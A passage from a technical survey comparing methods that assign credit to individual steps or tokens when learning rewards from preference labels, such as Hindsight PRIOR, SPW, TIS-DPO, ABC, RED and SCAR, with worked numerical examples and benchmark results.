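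The labels can counteract this if enough pairs differ in whether the arm drops the object. The reward model can also represent a penalty as a small positive reward, because adding the same amount to every step doesn't change a comparison between segments of equal length. This is compatible with the targets only if the penalised step has a low weight. Meta-World and DeepMind Control rarely expose the problem, since almost all their rewards are zero or positive.

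Any error in the predicted return also carries over to the targets, and the same state can get different targets in different segments.

### The assumption about what a judge attends to

To justify the weights, Verma and Metcalf cite research on selective attention, according to which people evaluating behaviour attend only to the moments they need to evaluate it. They assume that these moments summarise the segment, that the states which summarise it best are those which best predict the future, and that the transformer's attention weights identify those states. Under these assumptions, a step with a high weight probably influenced the label.

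A person may reject a segment because the arm moves jerkily or passes too close to a glass, and neither may matter much for predicting the next state. In simulated robotics, the current positions, velocities and action almost completely determine the next state. A good world model could therefore put nearly all its attention on the last step of the segment, even if the moment that decided the person's preference came earlier.

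Verma and Metcalf checked whether this happens by plotting each layer's attention for a few manoeuvres. In their main example, the character in *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari platform game, jumps from a platform towards a rope. The transformer gave weight to earlier states and actions, including the point where the jump began. For this game and Meta-World's window and door tasks, they report a significant overlap between the states that matter for prediction and those that matter for the task. But they chose the manoeuvres themselves and judged the overlap by eye, so the plots show that the weights can be sensible without showing how often they are.

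They don't expect the attention weights to match a person's reward function, because a person may have preferences that the environment's dynamics do not reveal. They expect the weights to match only "critical events", which they loosely define as states that are enough to summarise a trajectory. They also note that different people may find different states important, and leave a comparison with human attention to future work.

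The experiments can't show whether the world model picks out the moments that people watch, because all the labels are synthetic and weight every step equally. Faster learning with these labels shows only that the targets help to recover the benchmark's reward function.

### Results on nine simulated tasks

Verma and Metcalf tested Hindsight PRIOR on six Meta-World tasks and three DeepMind Control tasks, with five random seeds per task. They compared it with PEBBLE and three other extensions of PEBBLE. SURF adds labels that the reward model predicts for unlabelled pairs, RUNE rewards the agent for exploring where the reward model is uncertain, and MRN (Meta-Reward-Net) adjusts the reward model according to how well the policy's Q-values fit the labels. All methods received the same number of labels on a given task.

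Verma and Metcalf scored each method relative to Soft Actor-Critic trained on the true reward. At each point in training, they divided the method's success rate (on Meta-World) or return (on DeepMind Control) by Soft Actor-Critic's, then averaged these ratios over the whole run. A method can therefore score higher by learning sooner or by reaching a better final policy.

| Task | PEBBLE | Best of SURF, RUNE and MRN | Hindsight PRIOR |
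|---|---|---|---|
| Window open | 0.40 | 0.45 (SURF) | 0.55 |
| Door open | 0.62 | 0.55 (SURF) | 0.65 |
| Drawer open | 0.59 | 0.59 (SURF and RUNE) | 0.68 |
| Sweep into | 0.51 | 0.62 (MRN) | 0.69 |
| Button press | 0.65 | 0.67 (RUNE) | 0.69 |
| Door unlock | 0.62 | 0.64 (SURF) | 0.68 |
| **Meta-World average** | **0.56** | **0.56 (SURF)** | **0.66** |
| Walker walk | 0.46 | 0.66 (SURF) | 0.60 |
| Cheetah run | 0.33 | 0.46 (MRN) | 0.51 |
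| Quadruped walk | 0.66 | 0.64 (SURF) | 0.65 |
| **DeepMind Control average** | **0.48** | **0.55 (SURF)** | **0.59** |

Hindsight PRIOR has the highest average on both benchmarks, about a fifth above PEBBLE. The gain varies widely between tasks: it is 0.18 on sweep-into and cheetah-run, but only 0.03 on door-open and 0.04 on button-press. On walker-walk, SURF scored 0.66 and Hindsight PRIOR 0.60, although Verma and Metcalf write that their method matches or exceeds the others on every task. On quadruped-walk, PEBBLE was ahead by 0.01, effectively a tie.

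In the learning curves for door-open, Hindsight PRIOR reached a 100 percent success rate after about 350,000 steps, compared with about 550,000 for the competing methods. It also needed fewer labels, because new ones are collected throughout training. On window-open, it reached 100 percent while other methods levelled off at 80 percent.

Verma and Metcalf report statistically significant gains over PEBBLE, with p-values of 0.006 on Meta-World and 0.008 on DeepMind Control. However, a paired test on just the three DeepMind Control scores in the table gives a p-value of about 0.2, because Hindsight PRIOR shows no gain on quadruped-walk. Three tasks are too few to establish a general advantage on locomotion. The Meta-World result is stronger, since Hindsight PRIOR beat PEBBLE on all six tasks.

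### Wrong labels and longer segments

People sometimes choose the wrong segment, so Verma and Metcalf also flipped 10, 20 or 40 percent of the labels on window-open. Hindsight PRIOR did better than PEBBLE at every error rate, and with 20 percent wrong labels it did better than PEBBLE with none. One likely reason is that a wrong label can change the predicted return but not the importance weights, which don't depend on labels. But window-open is one of the tasks where Hindsight PRIOR had a large lead with correct labels, and Verma and Metcalf don't report the same test on tasks where the lead was small.

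The main experiments used segments of 50 steps. Performance stayed about the same with segments of 200 steps, as it did for PEBBLE. This is somewhat reassuring, because a longer segment gives the transformer more steps to spread its attention over and makes the final prediction less relevant to the early steps.

Adding SURF's guessed labels to Hindsight PRIOR gave better results than SURF or PEBBLE, but no real improvement over Hindsight PRIOR alone. The two methods may compensate for the same shortage of labels.

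### The 2022 version with symbols

Verma and Metcalf (2022) had already used attention weights to help train a reward model in *Symbol Guided Hindsight Priors for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, but with a different loss. They applied a softmax to the estimated rewards in a segment, turning them into positive shares that add up to 1, and penalised the KL divergence (a measure of how much two distributions differ) between these shares and the attention weights.

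With weights of 0.1, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.3, this loss is zero when the reward for grasping is ln 5 (about 1.6) higher than the reward for approaching, and the reward for placing is ln 3 (about 1.1) higher than the reward for approaching. The 2022 loss therefore sets the differences between rewards, while the 2024 loss sets their ratios. The 2022 loss allows positive and negative rewards in the same segment, and an all-zero reward makes it zero only if the weights are equal.

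The 2022 method also computed a second set of weights using another transformer, which took both segments of a pair as input and predicted the label. The gradient of its prediction showed how much each step mattered. This was meant for pairs in which one segment wins only because something bad happens in the other, where attention within the winning segment is of little use. Hindsight PRIOR drops the second set and computes weights for each segment separately.

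"Symbol" refers to the inputs used to compute both sets of weights. These were true-or-false descriptions that a person can read, such as whether the agent is at the left edge, rather than the agent's raw observations. Hindsight PRIOR doesn't need these descriptions, which someone has to supply for each environment.

The reason for using attention also changed. In 2022, Verma and Metcalf defined important states as those the agent visits often, and argued that attention weights reflect this frequency. By 2024, they argued that attention weights approximate what a human judge notices. These two properties are often opposed. For example, a robot arm spends many steps moving and very few closing its gripper, but a judge may pay more attention to the gripper closing.

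The main test of the 2022 method used an 8-by-8 grid, where the agent had to reach the opposite corner and a program labelled segments closer to the goal as preferred. With 40 labels, the method learned a suitable reward and a policy that reached the goal, whereas PEBBLE needed 96. Neither method succeeded with segments of 3 or 5 steps.

PEBBLE's main failure with 40 labels was that it learned positive rewards everywhere, which gives an agent a reason to wander instead of finishing. Labels on segments of equal length don't show whether rewards should be positive or negative, and neither do the two softmax losses, which stay the same when a constant is added to every reward. This part of the 2022 method's advantage may therefore come from the limits on its reward model's output rather than from better credit. When Verma and Metcalf forced all rewards to lie between −1 and 0, both methods learned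 the best policy. The 2022 method still matched the true reward more closely, with a distance of 0.54 compared with 0.82 for PEBBLE, where 0 is a perfect match.

### Edited trajectories in PRIMT

*PRIMT* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) also learns from preference labels, but it finds the important steps by changing those steps. The labels come from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which compares two segments once from a text description of the movement and once from selected images. Weighted logical rules then combine the answers.

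When one segment clearly wins, GPT-4o identifies the steps that explain the preference and edits one of them as little as possible to make the segment worse. It may delay the gripper or shift its position slightly, and can smooth two or three steps on either side to keep the movement continuous. GPT-4o then compares the edited segment with the original, and the method keeps the edit only if the original wins. This produces up to five edited versions of each segment.

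An extra loss uses the positions of the edits. At an edited step it is

log(1 + exp(r(edited) − r(original))),

which falls as the original step's reward rises above that of the edited one. At every other step it is the squared difference between the two rewards, which keeps them the same. If the edit delays the grasp and both versions of that step currently have an estimate of 1, the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. It pushes the original grasp up by 0.5 and the delayed one down by 0.5.

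If the two segments differ only at the grasp, the ordinary preference loss has the same effect as the extra loss. It raises predicted rewards in the preferred segment and lowers them in the other, so the updates cancel on the shared steps and only those at the grasp remain. Most of the credit assignment in PRIMT therefore comes from creating nearly identical pairs. The extra loss makes a difference when an edit covers several steps or when smoothing changes the neighbouring steps.

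Wang and colleagues used R² to measure how closely the learned rewards matched the true ones. R² is 1 for a perfect match, 0 for always predicting the average true reward, and negative for predictions worse than that. Their results on five robot-arm tasks follow.

| Task | PRIMT | Without the extra loss | Without edited segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peg insertion | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Picking an object | 0.84 | 0.01 | 0.34 |
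| Stacking a cube | 0.78 | −1.31 | −2.28 |
| Button press | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| Door open | 0.64 | −1.19 | 0.15 |

PRIMT had the best match on all five tasks. On picking and door-open, using edited segments without the extra loss gave a worse match than using none, which suggests that the edits often changed more than the decisive step. Removing either component also lowered the final success rate on the two tasks where Wang and colleagues tested this.

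GPT-4o leaves the rest of the segment unchanged, so its edits don't show what would have happened next. For example, a failed grasp could precede steps in which the arm carries the object anyway. Small delays and shifts reduce this problem, but they also restrict what can be learned about a step's later consequences. The paper cites Hindsight PRIOR as earlier work but doesn't include it in the experiments, so the results don't show whether edits identify important steps better than attention does.

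### World models and explanations with known rewards

Two methods from late 2026 use predictions or explanations to assign credit, but learn from actual rewards instead of preference labels. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) uses the world model's predictions, not its attention. The model predicts the results of several possible actions, and a critic network trained on real returns estimates the value of each predicted result. An action can then get credit for making success possible even if the reward comes later. The gains were largest on text-based household and science tasks with preparatory steps, such as heating an object before putting it in place. The main tests covered one 4-billion-parameter language model and episodes of at most 40 steps.

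*Beyond Temporal Proximity* (Corcoll, Wei and Gilligan-Lee, 2026) introduces explanatory world models, which explain past outcomes rather than predict future states. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reads a finished episode, names the earlier events that best explain an outcome, and gives each a weight between 0 and 1. The method rescales the weights to add up to 1 and moves the outcome's reward to those events in proportion. It can then repeat the process for each event, which moves credit further back while keeping the total return the same.

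In one example from the survival game Crafter, the agent gets a reward of 4 at the end of the episode. The first round of redistribution moves this reward to collecting wood, making a wooden sword and collecting stone. The second moves part of it to earlier actions that made these possible, such as placing a table and making a pickaxe. Collecting wood gets the largest share, about 1.6 to 1.8, because it contributed to several later achievements.

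Corcoll and colleagues gave the agent its reward only at the end and varied the maximum episode length from 150 to 1,000 steps. PPO alone hardly improved on random play. At 1,000 steps, their method earned about twice the return of LaRe, which also uses a language model to divide a return. In WordCraft, a game about combining items, all three methods solved the tasks with two combinations, but only theirs solved those with three.

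Like Hindsight PRIOR, this method has non-negative weights, so every event that explains a positive reward gets positive credit. Unlike Hindsight PRIOR, it divides a known amount. The explanations don't depend on the reward function, so the same procedure could in principle divide a reward model's predicted return, although Corcoll and colleagues did not test it with preference labels.

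## Weighting steps inside the preference model

Hindsight PRIOR keeps the plain sum of rewards in the preference model and uses a second loss to pull the reward estimates towards separate targets. A method can instead put importance weights in the preference model, so that each label affects some steps more than others. This needs no second loss, but it assumes that the judge weighs steps by importance rather than equally.

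### The weighted Bradley–Terry model and its gradient

With an importance weight wₜ for each step, the weighted return of segment A is

R_w(A) = Σ wₜ r(sₜ, aₜ),

and the preference probability depends on the difference between two such returns:

P(A ≻ B) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(R_w(A) − R_w(B)))]

Raising the estimate at step t by a small amount now raises the weighted return by wₜ times that amount. The derivative of the loss with respect to the estimate is therefore

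−wₜ(1 − P) in the preferred segment and +wₜ(1 − P) in the rejected one.

A step with twice the weight of another gets twice the gradient from the label, and a step with a weight of zero gets none. The method computes the weights beforehand, so training can't reduce the loss by changing them.

The reward stays Markovian, although a step's weight may depend on the whole segment. The policy trains on r(s, a) without the weights, so it can collect rewards for new behaviour that nobody has compared or weighted. But the reward is then learned with the weights and used without them, which is the mismatch that Taranovic and colleagues describe. The model can also learn the wrong rewards if its weights differ from those the judge applied.

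A weight in the preference model determines how strongly a label affects a step, whereas a reward target also sets the direction of that effect. In the earlier example, a weight of 0.5 on dropping the object gave the drop a positive target because the segment's return was positive. Inside the preference model, the same weight would give the drop half of the downward push whenever its segment lost a comparison, so a large weight can help the model learn a penalty.

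*Preference Transformer* (2023) also uses a weighted sum, but it learns the weights from the labels through attention over the whole segment. Its reward at each step depends on the segment up to that step, so it is non-Markovian, as RUDDER's shares are.

### Search-Based Preference Weighting

Gao and colleagues call their method Search-Based Preference Weighting (SPW). It takes its weights from one or more expert demonstrations in four steps:

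1. For each state and action in a labelled segment, SPW searches all the demonstrations for the most similar state and action.
2. It records the distance dₜ between them, for example the ordinary Euclidean distance.
3. It converts the distances in the segment into weights with a softmax, wₜ = exp(−dₜ/τ) / Σ exp(−dₖ/τ), where the sum runs over the steps of the segment.
4. It fits the reward model with the weighted Bradley–Terry loss.

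The temperature τ controls how uneven the weights are. A low temperature puts nearly all the weight on the step closest to the demonstration, and a high one makes the weights almost equal. Suppose the four steps of the robot-arm segment have distances of 2, 0, 1 and 0.5, and τ is 1.

| | Approach | Grasp | Carry | Place | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest expert step | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | |
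| exp(−distance) | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.61 | 2.11 |
| Weight | 0.06 | 0.47 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 1 |
| Upward push when P = 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.5 |

When this segment is compared with the one in which the arm only hovers, the four hovering steps each have a weight of 0.25, because they are equally far from the demonstration, and each gets a downward push of 0.125. Approaching gets a net push of −0.47, while grasping, carrying and placing get +0.24, +0.09 and +0.14. The plain sum couldn't separate those last three steps, but with the weights, one label ranks them in the order of their true rewards, provided that their distances to the demonstration happen to follow that order.

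Weights based on distance from an expert's behavior don't necessarily reflect how important each step is, because the distance only measures resemblance. A step that matches the expert's opening movement gets as much weight as one that matches the expert's grasp.

The weights also add up to 1 in every segment, even one that never comes near the demonstration. The softmax depends only on the differences between distances, so distances of 12, 10, 11 and 10.5 produce the same weights as 2, 0, 1 and 0.5.

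This matters most in rejected segments, where the step most like the expert's gets the strongest downward push. Suppose the arm approaches, grasps, drops the object and then hovers, at distances of 2, 0, 3 and 3. The grasp now has a weight of 0.81 and the drop 0.04. If this segment loses to the successful one when P is 0.5, the grasp gets an upward push of 0.24 and a downward push of 0.41. The label therefore lowers the estimate for grasping, although the arm made the same grasp in both segments. With the plain sum, the two pushes on the grasp would cancel.

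### Weighted averages and the size of the reward

SPW's weights add up to 1, so its weighted return is an average. When the temperature is infinite, SPW matches the plain model only up to scale, although Gao and colleagues write that it becomes the plain model. With equal weights over 50 steps, the return is the mean reward, and the rewards must be 50 times as large to give the same probabilities as a plain sum. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which policy is best, but it can change how well a learning algorithm works with fixed settings.

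Averaging also makes the push fade more slowly. In the four-step example, returns of 4 and 2 become means of 1 and 0.5, so P falls from 0.88 to 0.62 and 1 − P rises from 0.12 to 0.38. If a reward model's outputs were limited to values between −1 and 1, two weighted averages could differ by at most 2, and P could never exceed 0.88.

### Results with one demonstration

Gao and colleagues tested SPW offline, so the agent learned from a fixed collection of past behaviour and couldn't try anything new. The behaviour came from earlier training runs on eight Meta-World tasks, and the single demonstration came from a policy trained with Soft Actor-Critic. Every reward-learning method used Implicit Q-Learning to train the policy. The strongest competitor that used only preference labels was LiRE, from *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*. LiRE builds ranked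 lists of trajectories and derives many preference pairs from them.

The table gives the average success rate over five runs, in percent.

| Task | Plain sum, 100 labels | LiRE, 100 labels | SPW, 100 labels | Plain sum, 200 labels | LiRE, 200 labels | SPW, 200 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peg unplug | 32.8 | 34.8 | 45.2 | 28.4 | 39.6 | 63.2 |
| Box close | 1.6 | 16.8 | 46.8 | 2.0 | 25.6 | 41.2 |
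| Sweep | 40.4 | 46.4 | 50.0 | 23.2 | 28.4 | 74.8 |
| Sweep into | 32.4 | 54.8 | 57.6 | 24.8 | 56.0 | 64.4 |
| Handle pull | 30.0 | 61.2 | 53.2 | 27.4 | 65.4 | 59.0 |
| Dial turn | 34.0 | 44.8 | 46.4 | 44.0 | 50.4 | 48.4 |
| Drawer open | 92.4 | 80.0 | 99.2 | 94.8 | 90.0 | 100.0 |
| Lever pull | 98.0 | 94.8 | 98.4 | 95.2 | 93.2 | 98.4 |
| **Average** | **45.2** | **54.2** | **62.1** | **42.5** | **56.1** | **68.7** |

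SPW improved on the plain sum on every task. The largest gain at 200 labels was on sweep, and on box-close the plain model almost never succeeded. Drawer-open and lever-pull left little room for improvement. LiRE did better than SPW on handle-pull with either number of labels, and slightly better on dial-turn with 200 labels. Success rates often varied by 10 to 15 points between runs, so the small differences mean little, but the gap on box-close is far too large to be noise.

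SPW had a demonstration that the plain model and LiRE lacked, which could explain some of its advantage. Gao and colleagues therefore gave the same demonstration to other methods. D-REX, which creates extra preference pairs in which the expert's behaviour beats ordinary behaviour, averaged 45 percent with 200 labels. Another method, which first trained the reward model to reproduce a reward based on similarity to the demonstration and then fitted it to the labels, averaged 31 percent. The demonstration was evidently much more useful for weighting steps than for providing rewards.

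Similarity alone wasn't enough either. SEABO, which uses no labels and rewards the agent directly for staying close to the demonstration, reached 54.4 percent on sweep but only 1.6 percent on drawer-open and 0 percent on lever-pull.

Gao and colleagues also collected 200 human labels on each of two tasks. With these labels, SPW succeeded in 56.4 percent of attempts on box-close and 70.0 percent on sweep-into, compared with 19.2 and 39.2 percent for Preference Transformer and 2.0 and 40.4 percent for D-REX. Gao and colleagues suggest that SPW does well because a few key states drive human preferences. The test supports using SPW with human labels, but it doesn't establish that explanation, because it had no plain-sum comparison and didn't record which moments the annotators considered. SPW's success rates were higher than with synthetic labels, but the annotators compared different segments,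 taken from policies of different skill levels, which may have made the pairs easier to judge.

Adding SPW's weights to LiRE gave worse results than either method alone. LiRE uses a linear preference model instead of the exponential one, and Gao and colleagues suspect that the weights let the gap between the rewards of preferred and rejected segments grow without limit.

### The same weights as reward targets

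Gao and colleagues also used their demonstration-based weights as targets in a second loss, as Verma and Metcalf do with attention weights. This comparison separates the source of the weights from how training uses them. The table shows percentage success rates with 200 labels.

| Task | Plain sum | Weights as targets | Weights in the preference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep | 23.2 | 36.8 | 74.8 |
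| Handle pull | 27.4 | 32.8 | 59.0 |
| Dial turn | 44.0 | 38.4 | 48.4 |

Gao and colleagues attribute the difference to a conflict between the second loss and the preference loss. The two losses need not conflict within a single segment. As in Hindsight PRIOR with fixed targets, the second loss only moves credit between steps, while the preference loss changes only the return. If each step has a separate estimate, their gradients are orthogonal, and rewards proportional to the weights can satisfy both losses.

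The two losses can conflict when segments share steps. The grasp has a weight of 0.47 in the successful segment and 0.81 in the one where the arm drops the object. If the reward model predicts a return of 4 for both segments, the targets for the same grasp are 1.9 and 3.2. A Markovian reward can't match both targets, and a compromise can change the returns that the preference loss fits. The losses can also conflict if training adjusts the targets, because shrinking all the rewards reduces the second loss but narrows the gap between the two segments' returns.

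The results don't show that such a conflict caused the gap. A serious conflict should make the version with targets worse than the plain model, but that version averaged 36 percent on these tasks, compared with 32 percent for the plain model. With 100 labels, both averaged about 35 percent, while SPW reached about 50. It seems more likely that the targets had little net effect, perhaps because the second loss was too weak or because its benefits and harms cancelled out. Repeating the test with several strengths of the second loss would help decide between these explanations.

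The comparison favours putting demonstration-based weights in the preference model, at least on these three tasks. It doesn't show how attention weights would perform there.

### Steps marked by people

The most direct way to find out which steps mattered is to ask the person who chose. In *PREDILECT* (Holk, Marta and Leite, 2024), participants explained their choices in their own words. From each explanation, GPT-4 extracted the features mentioned, whether the person liked the robot's behaviour on each one, and whether the feature's value was high or low. For example, it turned a comment about staying further from people into a positive judgment of a high distance. A search then found the stretch of the preferred segment where that distance was greatest and marked it as a positive highlight.

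PREDILECT uses the highlights to add loss terms meant to raise the rewards in positive highlights and lower those in negative ones, instead of scaling the gradient of the existing preference loss. The added terms are linear in the reward, so their gradient with respect to the reward stays the same even when the model already predicts the label confidently, whereas a gradient scaled by an importance weight shrinks in proportion to 1 − P. A negative highlight can also lower the reward for a bad step inside a preferred segment, which a positive weight can't do.

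Holk and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot moving among three people, with 20 participants and 400 preferences in each group. The policy's reward levelled off at just above 0.8 with explanations and around 0.6 without them. Participants explained 61 percent of their choices. GPT-4 identified the right features in 86 percent of cases, judged against a human reader, but about 12 percent of the features it reported were not in the explanation. In a separate test without people, PREDILECT learned faster with half as many labels. However, the simulated teacher for the running cheetah highlighted forward speed, which the task mainly rewards, so the highlights revealed much of what PREDILECT was supposed to learn.

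Marking steps or passages need not take much longer than comparing whole segments. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), annotators highlighted the passages they liked or disliked in two responses, gave reasons and chose the better response. This took 455 seconds per pair, compared with 419 for the choice alone. For robot videos, *Grana* (2026) reports that annotators needed 1.5 minutes per minute of video to mark subtasks and periods of poor execution, and 2.6 minutes to assign numerical scores. Reviewers accepted 90 percent of the marks but only 76 percent of the scores.

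In the text study, however, annotators agreed moderately on which response was better and hardly at all on which exact passages to mark. CH-Wang and colleagues note that the annotators may not have disagreed about the passages, because nobody had to mark every good or bad one. Giving unmarked steps a weight of zero would therefore discard steps that another annotator might have marked. The researchers instead had a language model rewrite the passages highlighted as disliked, one at a time, which produced new preference pairs without any weights.

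*Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses less detailed feedback. People tick the reasons for each choice, and the reward model learns to predict those reasons as well as the preference. The reasons can show that the robot's speed mattered, but not when in the segment it mattered.

### Token weights in direct preference optimization

Language models can learn from preference labels without a separate reward model. In direct preference optimization (DPO), the reward for each token, a word or part of a word, is

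β log [π(token) / π_ref(token)],

where π is the probability under the model in training, π_ref is the probability under a fixed copy from before training, and β is a constant. DPO adds up these rewards over each response and applies the Bradley–Terry loss. Weights can enter this sum as they do in SPW, but here there is no later stage in which a policy trains on unweighted rewards, because the language model is itself the policy.

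*RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) used human corrections to set such weights. Annotators corrected false statements in a model's descriptions of images, and training gave each corrected token five times the weight of an unchanged one, then divided every weight by the total. In a 60-token response with 10 corrected tokens, those 10 tokens carry half of the total weight.

Weighting the corrections added little. After ordinary fine-tuning, 65.1 percent of responses in a human evaluation contained false statements. Adding plain DPO on the corrected pairs reduced this to 57.5 percent. Weighting the corrections reduced it to 55.5 percent, only 3 fewer responses out of 146 than plain DPO. One likely reason is that the original and corrected texts are mostly identical, so comparing them already concentrates the effect on the corrections, as edited trajectories do in PRIMT.

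A related method in *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2023) works without pairs. It raises the probability of passages that people marked as good, lowers the probability of those they marked as bad, and in effect gives neutral ones a weight of zero.

Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024) estimated token weights automatically in *TIS-DPO*. They argue that DPO would work best on data in which every token of a response had the same expected reward, and they approximate such data with importance sampling, a standard correction for data drawn from the wrong distribution. The correction divides each token's advantage by its weight but leaves the penalty for departing from the original model unchanged. Solving for the best policy then gives a DPO loss in which each token's term is multiplied by its weight.

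The method estimates each token's weight using two language models, one that favours good responses and one that favours bad ones. The token's estimated reward is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the first model to its probability under the second, limited to between −0.5 and 1.5. The weight is the exponential of this reward in a preferred response and the exponential of its negative in a rejected one, so weights range from 0.61 to 4.5 in preferred responses and from 0.22 to 1.65 in rejected ones.

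Reversing the rule for rejected responses gives the strongest downward push to the tokens that look worst. This avoids a problem with SPW, which pushes down hardest on the step in a rejected segment that most resembles the expert's. Reversing the rule isn't enough to fix SPW, because a step far from the demonstration may be unusual without being bad.

In the strongest version, Liu and colleagues obtained the two models by running DPO once on the original labels and once with every label reversed. They then trained LLaMA2-7B, a 2023 language model, on a safety dataset and used a classifier to judge its responses to harmful requests.

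| Training method | Responses judged safe |
|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 74.4% |
| TIS-DPO, weights from prompting one model in two ways | 75.9% |
| TIS-DPO, weights from fine-tuning on good and bad responses | 89.6% |
| TIS-DPO, weights from DPO in both directions | 96.7% |
| TIS-DPO, equal weights | 74.9% |
| TIS-DPO, random weights | 21% |

Helpfulness scores hardly changed. The gain depended heavily on how Liu and colleagues estimated the weights, and the version based on prompts alone barely improved on plain DPO.

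Neither control fully isolates the effect of placing credit on the right tokens. Liu and colleagues drew the random weights from the range −0.5 to 1.5, so if the draws were uniform, about a quarter were negative and pushed their tokens in the wrong direction. This could explain much of the collapse to 21 percent. The equal-weight control also treats preferred and rejected responses alike, whereas the estimated weights can be almost three times as large in preferred responses. In training on a separate summarisation task, plain DPO lowered the rewards of both preferred and rejected responses, but TIS-DPO raised the rewards of the preferred ones. A constant larger weight on every preferred token might have produced some of the same benefit.

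## Spreading a reward model's score over the tokens of a response

Instead of using DPO, developers can fit a reward model to the preference labels and then use PPO to train the language model on its scores. The judged segment is now a whole response. The reward model takes the prompt and the finished response and produces one score, which PPO treats as the reward for the last token. Every earlier token gets only a small penalty for departing from the original language model (the KL penalty), which does not measure the response's quality.

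A 300-token response has 300 actions and one informative reward, much like the delayed-reward tasks RUDDER was designed for. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict the rewards still to come, but the critic has to learn from the same end-of-response scores. Three methods, ABC, RED and SCAR, divide the score among the tokens before PPO uses it. They leave the reward model unchanged, and each can mix its per-token rewards with the original end-of-response score in an adjustable proportion.

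### ABC: attention share times final score

Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take the shares from the reward model's own attention, and call the method Attention Based Credit (ABC). The reward model is a transformer that computes its score at the last token. ABC takes the final layer's attention weights at that token, averages them over the layer's parallel attention heads and rescales them to add up to 1 over the response. With wₜ for the resulting weight of token t and R for the final score,

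shareₜ = wₜ × R.

Hindsight PRIOR's reward targets have the same form, but its weights come from a world model that never receives a preference label. ABC's weights come from the network that produced the score, so they are more closely connected to the judgment. They also take little extra computation, because the reward model computes its attention anyway. In practice, ABC mainly requires that the reward model and the language model split text into the same tokens.

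### RED: the change in score as each token is added

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, apply RUDDER's rule with the reward model as the predictor. The share of token t is the score of the response up to and including that token, minus the score without it:

shareₜ = R(first t tokens) − R(first t − 1 tokens).

The reward model processes text from left to right, so one pass over the finished response produces an internal state for every token. RED applies the model's scoring layer to all of these states instead of only the last one, which adds almost no computation.

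The shares add up to the final score minus the score of the prompt alone. The prompt's score is the same for every response to that prompt, so leaving it out doesn't change which response is best, but it did affect training. When Li and colleagues added it back, spread equally over the tokens, the test score on one dataset fell from 3.48 to 2.77, still above plain PPO's 1.46.

### SCAR: the average contribution of each unit

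Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SCAR*, use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among the players who produced it. The players are N pieces of the response: tokens in short responses, phrases in medium-length ones and sentences in long ones. For any set S of pieces, v(S) is the reward model's score for a text that contains only those pieces, in their original order, with blanks in place of the rest. The method sets the value of the empty answer to 0. The share of piece i is

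shareᵢ = Σ [|S|! (N − |S| − 1)! / N!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S that doesn't contain i, and |S| is the number of pieces in S. In other words, SCAR adds the pieces one at a time, records how much each one changes the score, and averages over every possible order. The shares always add up to the full score. PPO receives each share at the last token of its piece.

An exact calculation requires scoring all 2^N sets of pieces, over a million for 20 pieces. SCAR therefore uses the Owen value, which first arranges the pieces into groups, such as the phrases of a sentence. To calculate one word's share, it tries every combination of words within that word's phrase but includes or leaves out each of the other phrases as a whole. With 16 words in four phrases of four, this reduces the number of texts to score from 65,536 to 464. SCAR nests groups inside larger groups,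 so the number of texts grows only with the square of N.

Even so, SCAR takes a lot of compute when it assigns credit to individual tokens. On a summarisation task with a 1-billion-parameter model, 1,000 training steps took 48 GPU hours with tokens and 7 with phrases. The two versions reached similar rewards, but Cao and colleagues ran each only once.

### One answer under the three rules

Suppose someone asks how to unblock a drain. The first part of the answer gives sound advice, and the second recommends mixing two cleaning products, which produces a toxic gas. The reward model scores the empty answer 0, the first part alone 1.5, the second part alone −0.5 and both together 0.5. Its attention is 0.4 on the first part and 0.6 on the second.

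| Rule | Sound advice | Dangerous advice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| RED | 1.5 | −1.0 | 0.5 |
| SCAR | 1.25 | −0.75 | 0.5 |
| ABC | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

RED scores the parts in the order they appear. The score rises from 0 to 1.5 after the sound advice and falls to 0.5 after the dangerous advice, so RED gives them 1.5 and −1.0. SCAR averages each part's effect over both possible orders. The sound advice adds 1.5 if it comes first and 1.0 if it comes second, so its share is 1.25. The dangerous advice changes the score by −0.5 if it comes first and −1.0 if it comes second, so its share is −0.75. If the language model had written the dangerous advice first and the combined score had stayed the same, RED would have given that advice −0.5, but SCAR's shares would not have changed.

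ABC gives the dangerous part the larger reward. The reward model may attend to that part because it is dangerous, but every share has the same sign as the final score, as with Hindsight PRIOR's targets. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this limit, but note that a response with both good and bad parts tends to score near zero, which keeps the misplaced rewards small.

That reassurance depends on the reward model's zero point, which preference labels don't determine. If we add 2 to every score in the example, including the score of the prompt alone, the scores fit the labels equally well, but the shares change as follows.

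| Rule | Sound advice | Dangerous advice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| RED | 1.5 | −1.0 | 0.5 |
| SCAR | 2.25 | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| ABC | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

RED's shares stay the same because the extra 2 cancels in every subtraction. SCAR sets the empty answer's score to 0 regardless of what the model would have given it, so it divides the extra 2 equally between the parts, and the dangerous part now has a small positive share. SCAR's two shares still differ by 2.0. ABC multiplies every share by five, so the dangerous part gains more than the sound one.

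A positive share doesn't necessarily make a passage more likely. PPO reinforces a token only if the rewards from that point on exceed the critic's prediction, and a critic can learn to predict a constant bonus. ABC's shares are harder for the critic to correct for, because they vary with both the attention weights and the score.

### Which shares depend on later text

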